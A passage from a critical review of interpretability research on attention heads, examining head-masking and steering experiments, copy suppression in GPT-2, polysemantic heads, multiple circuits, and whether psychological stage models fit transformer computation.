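Ma and colleagues also tested whether later functions depend on earlier ones. They masked the heads for one of the four basic functions throughout a chain of sub-questions in Llama3.1-8B and fed the model's own answers into the later steps. With retrieval heads masked, accuracy fell to 0% on calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. With recall heads masked, it also fell to 0% on inference, logical reasoning and decision-making. Masking semantic or syntactic heads reduced accuracy far less, with most scores between 57% and 100%.

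They read this as evidence that the model is organised hierarchically, with basic functions supporting advanced ones. But the chain of sub-questions is itself hierarchical. If the masked model gets the price of the subscription wrong, it will also get the discount wrong, however well its calculation heads work. The zeros could come entirely from errors that the researchers passed along in the prompt.

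A score of exactly zero on four functions is also suspicious. Many of the original questions have only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, so a model that had lost only its ability to retrieve should still match its earlier answer occasionally. The heads stayed masked during the later steps, and the model may have been producing unusable text. Ma and colleagues show no result for random heads in this test. Giving the masked model the correct earlier answers would rule out errors passed down the chain as the cause of any remaining failures.

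The other scores seem to be based on very few questions. For example, 57.14% fits 4 out of 7, and 76.92% fits 10 out of 13, or multiples of these.

### Boosting the heads

The last experiment measures whether answers are correct. It uses 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 49 questions whose answers appear word for word in a paragraph. Besides masking heads, Ma and colleagues boosted them by adding a direction to each head's output, calculated as

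$$\text{dir} = (\text{average output on questions answered correctly}) - (\text{average output on questions answered incorrectly})$$

| Test | Intervention | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph questions | None | 57.14 | 36.73 | 57.14 | 51.02 |
| Paragraph questions | Retrieval heads masked | 0 | 0 | 14.29 | 12.24 |
| Paragraph questions | Retrieval heads boosted | 63.26 | 44.90 | 61.22 | 69.38 |
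| GSM8K | None | 82 | 64 | 94 | 91 |
| GSM8K | Calculation heads masked | 38 | 34 | 34 | 37 |
| GSM8K | Calculation heads boosted | 84 | 66 | 94 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Semantic heads boosted | 84 | 65 | 94 | 93 |

Masking had large effects. In one example, a model with its calculation heads masked set out the right method for solving two equations but worked out 4 × 27 as 100. Llama3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 64% to 34%, which is striking because masking the same kind of heads had seemed to do less harm than masking random ones, judged by similarity to the original answer. Ma and colleagues suggest that the remaining correct answers come from memory or from questions that need no real computation. But the table has no row for random heads or for another function's heads, so we can't tell how much of the loss is specific to calculation.

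Boosting raised mathematics scores by only 2, 2, 0 and 1 questions out of 100, and boosting the semantic heads worked just as well. Gains this small could easily be noise, though Ma and colleagues say that performance "consistently improves" and take this as a sign that the functions work together.

The gains on paragraph questions were larger, at 3, 4, 2 and 9 questions out of 49, but they may still be weak evidence about retrieval. The direction separates correct answers from incorrect ones, so it could encode something general about correctness. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* also found, for truthfulness, that a good edit can work through randomly chosen heads, and Ma and colleagues didn't test random heads here.

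Ma and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness in their framework, which is that it assumes each head has one function, though a head may serve several or change with context. They describe the method inconsistently on this point, calling it "multi-label" in the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version even though the data set gives each sub-question a single label.

### "Cognitive heads" in reasoning models

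Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, use the term "cognitive heads" differently. They studied reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, and asked which heads respond when a model checks its work or changes its approach.

One study split each chain of thought at the blank lines and labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a phrase such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "hold on", and "linear" otherwise. It then trained a separate probe for each head to predict a step's label from the head's output at the end of the step. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probes for some heads were more than 85% accurate, while probes on randomly chosen tokens stayed near chance. The heads with the most accurate probes were more common in the deeper layers.

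To test whether these heads affect the reasoning, Zhang and colleagues took the 7% with the highest probe accuracy and subtracted a multiple of each head's average output on non-linear steps. On one problem, the model normally took 17 steps. It took 12 when they suppressed the non-linear direction and 45 when they strengthened it. All three answers were correct. Over 100 problems, the number of steps changed with the strength of the edit, but hardly changed when they edited the 7% of heads with the lowest probe accuracy.

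This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that editing these heads changes how long the model keeps reconsidering. It is less clear what the heads do. The labels come from keywords, so a head could score well by detecting the word "Wait" in a step. The subtracted vector is the head's average output on non-linear steps, not the difference between its outputs on non-linear and linear steps, so it includes whatever the head writes on every step. Randomly chosen heads would be a fairer control than the heads with the worst probes, which the researchers chose because they carried little of the signal.

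Zhang and colleagues turned the edit into a method called CREST, which removes the non-linear direction from a head's output without changing the output's size. On a set of competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 72.5% to 90% correct and used 38% fewer tokens. In most other tests, accuracy rose little or not at all, though the model usually still used fewer tokens. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 84.8%, while another method that stops the reasoning early reached 89.0% with fewer tokens.

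CREST worked best when it edited about 38% of all heads. That is good for a practical tool, but it weakens the claim that a small subset of heads controls these behaviours.

### Vision-language models and later studies

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) repeats the design of *Cognitive Mirrors* on models that take both images and text. The two papers share some authors. The newer study uses 1,409 questions and 5,744 sub-questions, with eight functions that include recognising basic visual features and recalling visual knowledge. It improves the method by giving each head its own probe for each function, using a language model to judge whether answers are correct, and averaging the main masking results over five runs with significance tests.

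They also patched the heads, replacing their outputs with outputs from sub-questions that need a different function. In one Qwen model, masking the heads for recalling knowledge about language left 57% of those answers correct, while patching them left 13%. For the inference heads, masking left 0% correct and patching left 14%. Both methods lower accuracy, but they would rank the functions differently.

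Jiang and colleagues define a function's heads as the 10% with the highest probe accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they report that 18% of the selected heads serve more than one function. If eight sets of that size were chosen at random, about a third of the selected heads would fall in more than one, so the real sets overlap less than expected by chance. The low overlap may come partly from how the probes were trained, because each probe learns to distinguish its own function from the other seven.

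The results on outside benchmarks are weaker than Jiang and colleagues' summary, which reports a significant drop "across all models" after masking. On OK-VQA, which asks questions about images that need outside knowledge, masking the heads for recognising objects and scenes cut the smallest Qwen model's score from 54% to 7%, but the other five models' scores changed by no more than 3 points. On a benchmark of visual arithmetic, masking the mathematics heads cut two models' scores from over 90% to 13% or less. Three of the other four had started at 20% or below, so their scores could not fall far.

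Two studies from 2026 extend the method but do not independently check the original result. *Attention in Space* applies the elbow rule and masking to spatial reasoning in vision-language models, and reports that fewer than 9% of heads have importance scores above 0.001. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* probes for "value heads", masks the top 10% and finds similar sparse patterns in several models. An elbow rule or a top-10% rule will return a set of heads for almost any label, so the evidence has to come from masking that set and comparing the effect with good controls.

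Other recent work studies components besides heads. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning, and measures how much the most important neurons for each task overlap. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages attention and FFNs separately, then gives the models a test adapted from the study of aphasia. The two kinds of damage produced different patterns of symptoms. A search that covers only heads would miss whatever the FFNs contribute to a function. In Cabannes and colleagues' small transformers, the FFNs did all of the arithmetic.

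## Whether one head has one function

Ma and colleagues assume that each attention head has one function. Stage labels depend on the same assumption, because placing name movers under in-context identification (ICI) or induction heads under latent reasoning (LR) makes sense only if those heads do roughly the same job wherever they are active. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does different jobs on different inputs.

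### A head with one main job

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is one of the two negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the logit of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied this head on ordinary web text and found one behaviour behind most of its effect. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
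2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers first sampled from the 5% of cases where the head affects predictions most, which account for half of its benefit to the model. 80% of the sample fitted this description.

They then tested the head's two circuits separately, from the weights alone. When the head attends to a single token, that token's own logit is among the ten it lowers most for 84.70% of the vocabulary. When the query contains only the prediction of one token, that token gets the highest attention score for 95.72% of the vocabulary.

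Their last test measures how much of the head's effect the description covers. They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, keeping its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowers those tokens' own logits. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

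where each $D$ is a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from their normal values. As an invented example, if ablating the head moved the predictions by 0.100 and keeping only copy suppression moved them by 0.023, the description would explain 77%. The actual result was 76.9%, and it rose to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where the head matters most.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is strong evidence that a head can have one main job on all kinds of text. It also shows how a head can seem to have several jobs when researchers describe it too narrowly. Olsson and colleagues found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the logit of the token that an induction head would raise. Head 10.7 scores higher than any other head in the model both on anti-induction and on copy suppression in the name task. One mechanism would produce both results, because in both cases earlier layers predict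 a token, either a name or a random token, that already occurs in the text.

The same reasoning applies when a head seems to change role after an ablation. When researchers remove the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's recovery to this. The negative heads keep the same function even though their contributions change a lot.

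The analysis doesn't explain when copy suppression activates or how strongly, and it covers one head in a small model. A similar test of weights in GPT-2 Medium picked out two of the three most negative heads on the name task, while the effect was weaker in the Pythia models.

Even though head 10.7 has a stable function, its stage is unclear. Zheng and colleagues put negative name movers under ICI, and the head does find an earlier token. But it responds to a prediction the model has already made and writes directly to the logits, which seems closer to expression preparation (EP). The closest match in the survey's psychological models may be the step in Wang and Chiew's model where the solver evaluates a candidate solution. The four stages don't include that step.

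### The same heads in different tasks

If heads perform the same function across tasks, circuits for related tasks should share them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium and compared it with the circuit for Colored Objects, a task in which the model must name the colour of one of several objects in the prompt. The two circuits shared about 78% of their heads, and interventions suggested that they work in largely the same way.

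Heads that copy people's names can also help with colours, so "name mover" seems too narrow a name. The evidence still supports the stage label, because copying a selected word from the prompt fits ICI in both cases.

However, both tasks require the model to pick one word from the prompt and reject others, so the overlap is weak evidence about whether the same heads would have the same functions in arithmetic or translation. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Nainani and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit also persists when the prompt changes, but with extra connections.

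*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* also reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts had some effect on prompts in ordinary language, which suggests partial reuse. But both kinds of prompt require a yes-or-no answer, so the experiment can't distinguish shared heads that combine evidence (LR in the survey's terms) from shared heads that process the answer (EP).

### Heads with many jobs

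Other evidence suggests that some heads are polysemantic. Some of Li and colleagues' heads reversed their effect when the false statement was expanded into a longer paragraph, and Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads also tend to have high induction scores.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another model's internal vectors as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary, where each item ideally has one recognisable meaning. Krzyzanowski and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in 2024 to inspect every head in GPT-2 Small, and their work led to an estimate that about nine in ten heads have several unrelated roles.

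If the estimate is right, most heads need more than one description, and perhaps more than one stage. But it depends on people judging whether the dictionary items for a head have something in common. Head 10.7 suppresses "Adobe" in one text, "Beijing" in another and "cocaine" in a third. Someone sorting these by topic could list three roles, although McDougall and colleagues found one rule that covers them all.

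*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) counts where attention goes, which avoids this kind of judgement. It covers all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. For each head and current token, it divides the attention among twelve "operations", defined by where the attended token is or how it relates to the current one.

The count leaves out sinks, which are tokens such as the one that opens the text. Heads tend to attend to these when they have nothing useful to read, and about 60% of all attention goes there. The rest divides as follows:

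| Where the attention goes | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words 65 or more tokens back (outside the twelve operations) | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |
| Induction targets | 3.4% |
| Earlier copies of the current token, or the token before them | 2.5% |

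The typical head mixes several operations. The median head's largest operation accounts for 23% of its non-sink attention, and Oskin classifies 1,005 heads as "diffuse", 18 as mixed and 1 as nearly pure.

These figures depend on how finely one divides the operations. Counting distant function words as another operation reduces the number of diffuse heads to 932. Merging the operations into four families makes 191 heads nearly pure, all of which attend to nearby tokens.

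The finer divisions can also split a single function. If a head always attends to the most recent name, and that name is equally often 5, 12, 40 or 100 tokens back, the head's attention is divided equally among four operations. The head would count as diffuse, with 25% in each operation, even though a short description covers everything it does.

Attention also only partly shows what a head contributes. Oskin calls the identification behavioural and did not ablate heads to test these roles. So the census is good evidence that most heads in this model spread their attention widely when reading novels, but it can't show that they have many causal functions.

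A smaller result from the study is harder to reconcile with the four stages. Thirteen heads in layers 15 to 22 attend to earlier occurrences of the current word, and what followed those occurrences helps predict the model's next token. Like induction heads, all thirteen attend more to an occurrence when more of the preceding text matches. Head 18.0, for instance, gives a token about 21 times the head's average attention at that distance when the token follows a one-token match, and about 176 times when it follows a two-token match.

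But the same group of heads also seems to select by content. Oskin looked at cases where these heads pointed to the right continuation and a longest-match rule did not. In about 80% of these cases, the selected occurrence shared no preceding token with the current text. In one passage, the heads completed "to pay the" using "to tell the coach" from earlier in the scene.

Oskin equates these heads with the retrieval heads of earlier work but doesn't check the match head by head. If they are the same heads, they fall under LR as induction heads and under ICI as retrieval heads.

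### Labels that moved when the test changed

A head's label can also change with the test used to assign it. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) needed a list of heads with known functions to check a new way of comparing heads by their weights. They started from Wang and colleagues' labels for GPT-2 Small and recomputed the attention scores behind some of them, using strings of 100 random tokens that each occur twice.

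| Label | Heads in the indirect-object study | Heads after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.1, 0.5, 3.0 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.0, 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 |

Under the new scores, two of the four original induction heads lost the label and four other heads gained it. Wang and colleagues could still be right, because they looked for heads that affect the answer in the name task, while the new scores measure where a head attends in random text. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 can affect the answer without scoring high on random text. But a catalogue that lists "induction heads" without naming the test could refer to either set.

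The revised list also hides some overlap, because Yamagiwa and colleagues gave each head one label and added new labels only to heads that had none. The ten heads with the highest induction scores include two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), a backup name mover (10.1) and head 10.7. The two name movers would move from ICI to LR if the researchers had prioritized the induction score.

Head 10.7 attends to the token that an induction head would copy, but it lowers that token's logit. A catalogue based on attention alone would misclassify it as an induction head.

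In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) changed a label within one study. He looked for heads that test whether the current token has occurred before, and compared them to a Bloom filter, a data structure that checks whether an item is in a set. A Bloom filter sometimes wrongly returns yes, and does so more often as it fills up. He found four candidates in GPT-2 Small using 100 sets of sentences. One set, for example, had a sentence that repeats the word "doctor" and one that doesn't.

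In his first test of the errors, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer. When he fixed the length at 200 tokens, head 3.0 gave a false positive for every new token, even when the earlier text contained only five distinct tokens. Ordinary heads used as controls did the same. He therefore reclassified head 3.0 as a "prefix-attention head", which attends to earlier text whether or not the token has occurred before.

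The first three columns of figures below come from Balogh and the last two from Yamagiwa and colleagues, whose scores are average attention weights on repeated random tokens.

| Head | Attention to a repeated word, relative to baseline | False positives, 5 distinct tokens | False positives, 180 distinct tokens | Duplicate-token score | Attention to its own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 146× | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.133 | 0.918 |
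| 0.5 | 74× | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.703 | 0.639 |
| 1.11 | 53× | 62.7% | 100% | 0.030 | 0.900 |
| 3.0 | 51× | 100% | 100% | 0.660 | 0.163 |

The control was worth running, but the new label for head 3.0 seems to go too far. Balogh says the head responds strongly to repeated words because it attends to all earlier text, which includes those words. A head that attended evenly to earlier text would score about 1×, but head 3.0 scores 51×. Head 3.0 also has the second-highest duplicate-token score in the model.

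The two sets of results are consistent if head 3.0 attends to an earlier copy of the current token when there is one and spreads its attention over earlier text when there isn't. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 avoid false positives because they mostly attend to their own position when a token is new. On this reading, head 3.0 is a duplicate-token head that fails as a membership test, and both labels are correct, but on different inputs.

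Head 1.11 also reaches a 100% false positive rate once there are 50 distinct tokens. Balogh still classifies it as a membership tester because its error rate rises as the Bloom filter formula predicts, although the fit uses only five points. His ablations also suggest that all these heads contribute to processing new tokens as well as repeated ones.

None of these changes would move a head out of ICI, because attending to duplicates, checking for membership and attending to earlier text are all ways of reading the context. A head's stage label can therefore be right even when its type is wrong, unless the competing types belong to different stages, as name movers and induction heads do.

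### Several circuits for one behaviour

A head's role also depends on which circuit researchers place it in, and there may be more than one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections, which they call sheaves, that can perform a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

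The two sheaves found for the name task had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of roughly 32,500. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. In eight other tests, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that a behaviour doesn't have a single mechanism, and that each circuit is one valid version among many.

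They offer a mathematical reason for this. If each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer's logit, a model with thousands of connections has many subsets of connections that add up to nearly the same total. Since a model only has to rank one answer above another, small differences between the totals don't matter.

The 4.1% figure counts connections, so it is weaker evidence against head labels than it seems. GPT-2 Small has only 144 heads, and two sheaves could use many of the same heads but connect them differently. The figure isn't comparable with the 78% overlap between tasks, which counts heads.

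The sheaves may also share a core. Across 20 searches, they averaged 99.59% accuracy and had only 11 connections in common. But those 11 alone achieved more than 90% accuracy, so much of the variation could be in connections that the task hardly needs.

Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to three connections that reach 86.7% alone. These run from the input to the first FFN, then to the value input of head 10.7, then to the output. Head 10.7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally makes the right name less likely in this task.

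Copy suppression probably explains how this works. The head receives no information through its queries or keys, so it should attend about equally to every earlier token and lower the logit of each. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. The head still suppresses each token it attends to, but the result now favors the right answer instead of the wrong one.

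The researchers claim that no connection is indispensable. Removing the three connections from the sheaves found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers separated prompts by the order of the names, they found accurate sheaves without the three connections. This supports their claim, but it also suggests that "the name task" may be two tasks for the model, each with its own best route.

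The number of circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, Chen and colleagues found a minimum overlap of 6.4% between circuits that only had to get the right name. The minimum rose to 34.0% when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The stricter test still doesn't produce a unique circuit, but it rules out many shortcuts that happen to rank two names correctly.

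In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, a description of what a head reads and writes is a better basis for a stage label than the head's contribution to a circuit. Head 10.7 would look like part of Expression Preparation in the three-connection circuit, where it alone determines the answer, but like an obstacle in Wang and colleagues' circuit. In both circuits, it lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to.

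## Whether stages of human thought match how a transformer computes

Even if every attention head had one stable function, the four stages would imply more than a list of functions, because stages happen in order and each finishes before the next begins. Whether anything in a transformer fits that description depends on how a transformer runs and on what counts as evidence for a stage, a question psychologists have debated since the 1960s.

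### The case for the analogy

The best argument for something like the four stages comes from what the task requires, not from how brains work. Anything that answers a question about a text has to take in the text, supply what the text leaves out, combine the two and produce words. Some of these jobs depend on others, since nothing can combine two facts before it has both. We should therefore expect heads to fall roughly into groups like KR, ICI, LR and EP.

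Models also do some things in order within a single pass. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". At each layer, they used a tool that lists the words an internal vector makes the model more likely to produce. The number 21 reached the top of the list at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. A person doing the calculation in their head would reach these numbers in the same order.

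Zheng and colleagues write that the role of an attention head is, "as its name suggests", quite analogous to the functions of the human brain. (The name doesn't support the analogy, because "head" refers to one of several parallel copies of the attention mechanism.) They also argue that some findings about the brain may transfer to attention heads, and support this with a table of seven earlier studies.

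### The seven parallels

Four of the seven are about what models output. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), which shares four authors with the survey, reviews ways for models to check and revise their own answers. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that models, like people, handle logic problems better when the content is believable. Janik (2023) found that models, like people, remember the beginning and end of a list best, and argued that they learn this from human text rather than getting it from their architecture. Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of sounds, colours and tastes, and the ratings correlated with people's. Zheng and colleagues describe this result as a finding about "attention distributions", but the study compared ratings.

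Similar answers from people and a model are weak evidence that both followed similar steps, especially if the model was trained on human writing, because it could learn to repeat a human error without the process that causes it in people.

Two other studies compare models' internal activity with brain recordings. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) found that models that predict the next word better also predict brain responses to language better. Zheng and colleagues add that errors flow upwards in the brain to adjust its predictions, as the theory of predictive coding holds. That theory also requires signals that travel back down, and a transformer has no such signals within a forward pass. Mischler and colleagues (2024) come closest to supporting an order of stages, because they matched the order of a model's layers to the order in which brain areas process language. But they studied people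 listening to speech rather than solving problems, and they compared layers rather than heads.

The remaining entry is about specialised heads. Zheng and colleagues cite Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) for the claim that different heads have different roles, like regions of the brain. *The Geometry of Concepts: Sparse Autoencoder Feature Structure*, the paper they cite, is about the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Features that tend to be active together, such as those for mathematics and code, lie near one another, and Li, Michaud and colleagues liken these clusters to lobes of the brain. But the features are directions in a model's internal vectors, and many heads can write in the same direction. None of the seven studies, then, shows that heads divide up work the way parts of the brain do.

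### Where a stage would begin and end

Gurnee and colleagues also used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8. The prompt never mentions a spider, but the model's vectors in the middle layers encoded "spider". When the researchers replaced this with "ant", the model's answer changed to 6. So the model identifies the animal and uses it to find the number of legs.

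In the four-stage scheme, the model would read the description (ICI), recall the animal (KR), recall its number of legs (KR again) and prepare the answer (EP). The table shows how these steps might be spread over the prompt. Only the role of "spider" comes from the experiment, and the rest is a plausible guess.

| Layers | At "legs" | At "webs" | At "is" (END) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Join "number of legs" into a phrase | Join "animal that spins webs" into a phrase | Little to work with yet |
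| Middle | Settle on a likely next word, such as "on" | Arrive at "spider" | Collect the question and "spider" |
| Late | Raise the logit of "on" | Raise the logit of "is" | Find "8" and raise its logit |

The model processes all positions in parallel and predicts a next word at each one, although only the prediction at END matters for the answer. A single layer could therefore perform recall at "webs" and prepare output at "legs". A boundary between stages would have to fall at a different layer for each position.

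Heads in the same layer can't run in sequence either. They all read the residual stream as it stands after the previous layers, and the model adds their outputs together. If a KR head and an ICI head are in the same layer, neither runs before the other at any position.

Since a forward pass never returns to a layer, heads or FFNs in later layers have to supply the second fact. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the first fact arrives too late for this. They took a vector from a later layer and inserted it at an earlier one, so that the model could process it again through layers it had already passed. In some settings, at least one such insertion corrected the answer for more than half of the questions the model had got wrong.

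Someone who has worked out that the animal is a spider can reread the sentence and understand it differently. In a decoder-only model, heads at a new position can attend to the vectors at earlier positions again, but later tokens never change those vectors.

To run the same heads again, the model has to write a token, as it does in the parity problem. Gurnee and colleagues found a sign of this in school mathematics problems, where suppressing the representations behind the "spider" result did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. They suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise hold internally.

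The steps overlap even where they have an order. In the sum above, 21, 42 and 49 rose in the rankings together through the early middle layers before they separated.

Processing across layers can also look like reasoning followed by expression when the two belong to different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the readout moved through the layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven", and in the final layers to "edly", the rest of the word. The final layers were expressing the copied sentence, not the result of the calculation.

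### How psychologists test for stages

Sternberg's additive-factors method (1969) is the classic way to look for stages in people. In his best-known task, people memorise a few digits, see another digit and say as quickly as possible whether it was among them. Each extra digit to memorise adds about 38 milliseconds. Showing a blurred digit also slows people down. Sternberg reasoned that if memory load and blurring affect separate stages, and each stage starts when the one before it finishes, the total delay should be the sum of the two separate delays. The figures below are invented.

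| | 2 digits memorised | 6 digits memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 480 ms | 630 ms |
| Blurred digit | 550 ms | 700 ms |

Blurring adds 70 ms in both columns, and the four extra digits add 150 ms in both rows. This would suggest that people first clean up the image and then search their memory with the result. If they compared the blurred image itself with each memorised digit, every comparison would take longer, so blurring would add more time with six digits than with two.

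Sternberg used this reasoning to propose four stages: encoding the digit, comparing it with the memorised set, deciding yes or no, and organising the response. They resemble the survey's stages, except that reading comes before memory. But Sternberg based each boundary on a pattern in the data that could have turned out otherwise. Additive delays don't prove that the stages are separate, however, because McClelland (1979) showed that they can also arise when processes overlap and continuously pass on partial results, which is closer to how a transformer works.

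Researchers can't copy the test directly, because a forward pass runs through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard. They could replace reaction time with the logit difference between two answers, but then additivity would mean almost the opposite. The effects of two heads roughly add when the heads contribute to the answer independently, perhaps in the same layer, but not when they work one after the other.

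In the induction example from the beginning, the logit for B is 2.7 points above the logit for A when both heads work. Ablating the previous-token head reduces the difference to −0.6, a loss of 3.3. Ablating the induction head reduces it to 0, a loss of 2.7. If the losses added, ablating both would lower the difference by 6 points, but it lowers it by only 2.7, because the previous-token head has no effect without the induction head. So the interaction here is a sign that the heads work in sequence, whereas an interaction in reaction times would suggest a shared stage.

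Layer depth might be a better stand-in for time. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping an intermediate concept, such as the spider, took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. A researcher could make the animal harder to identify and see whether both points move later by the same number of layers. They could then make the number of legs harder to recall and see whether only the second point moves. An equal shift in the first test would be fair evidence that finding the animal is a separate step. But the delay can't be very long, because the model gets the answer wrong if identifying the animal takes too many layers.

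To test the survey's stages, the experiment would need heads labelled KR, ICI, LR and EP in one model, and a factor that should affect each group. Quirke treats recognising a request, selecting a computation and producing an answer as questions to ask about a component rather than as serial stages. This avoids assuming that the stages are serial, which such an experiment would have to show.

### Inferring a process from an active region

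Poldrack (2006) described a common mistake in brain imaging, which he called reverse inference. Researchers see activity in a region during some task, recall that earlier studies linked the region to, say, language, and conclude that the task involves language. This works only if the region is rarely active otherwise:

$$P(\text{language} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{language})\,P(\text{language})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{language})\,P(\text{language}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})}$$

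Poldrack tried this on Broca's area, using a database of imaging studies. The region was active in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8.5% of the others. Activity there would therefore raise the probability that a task involved language from 50% to about 69%. That is much weaker evidence than one might expect from the best-known language region in the brain.

Readers can make the same inference from a stage label. Suppose researchers call a head a memory head because it matters in questions about capitals, then find that it also matters in a logic puzzle. This may be only weak evidence that the model is recalling a fact to solve the puzzle. If the head matters on 90% of prompts that need recall and on 60% of those that don't (again, invented numbers), the finding raises the probability of recall from 50% to only 60%.

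The 60% is the useful number, but researchers can't measure it by testing a head only on the task where they found it. They have to test the head on ordinary text, as McDougall and colleagues did with head 10.7. They also have to define "active" carefully, because every head attends to something on every prompt. The effect of ablating a head is probably a better measure of its activity than attention.

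Reverse inference can still suggest hypotheses, and Poldrack didn't think researchers should give it up altogether. Zheng and colleagues present the recall step in their account of the name task as a finding, but it is a guess based on reverse inference.

### Stages derived from the layers

Another approach is to look for stages in the layers first and name the stages afterwards. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. From this and other measurements, they proposed four stages of their own.

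| Stage | What happens | Nearest stage in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Nearby tokens combine into words and phrases | ICI |
| Feature engineering | Layers build up information about the entities and the task | KR, with some ICI and LR |
| Prediction ensembling | Many components turn this information into predictions of the next token | EP |
| Residual sharpening | The last layers remove information that adds noise to the prediction | EP |

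The scheme matches the survey poorly. It has no separate stage for reasoning, and half of its stages concern output, for which the survey lists few heads. FFNs do much of the computation in the later stages, and a catalogue of heads would miss it.

The swapping experiment is also evidence against strict stages. Exchanging neighbouring layers did not ruin the predictions, as it should have if each layer needed the finished output of the one before it. The early layers are an exception, since removing the first does severe damage. Across much of the rest of the model, neighbouring layers seem to make small, fairly independent improvements, and order matters mainly over longer distances.

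Later work divides the layers differently. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a sharp change about halfway through Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, after which layers contributed much less. They found no evidence that the models used extra depth to chain more steps on multi-step problems. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers. If so, a "recall stage" in a larger model might just be a stretched version of one in a smaller model, which would at least help researchers compare the two.

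*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes early layers as producing rough guesses, mostly common words, that later layers replace. On multiple-choice questions, the models narrowed the answer to the option letters in the first half of the layers and chose among them only near the end. In the survey's terms, part of the expression stage comes before the reasoning stage.

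Gurnee and colleagues (2026) find three bands of layers, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. The workspace runs from about layer 38 to layer 92. Several measurements change near its start. For example, the concepts the researchers read from the vectors begin to persist from one token to the next, as a topic would if the model were keeping track of it. In the final layers, the researchers read the next word instead.

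Two halves, three bands and four stages could all be right, because each count comes from a different measurement. These divisions are better founded than stages borrowed from psychology, but the terms "sensory" and "motor" are also borrowed. Gurnee and colleagues also admit that they located the late boundary, between the workspace and the motor layers, after the fact and without a principled definition of what separates the two.

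### A workspace theory put to the test

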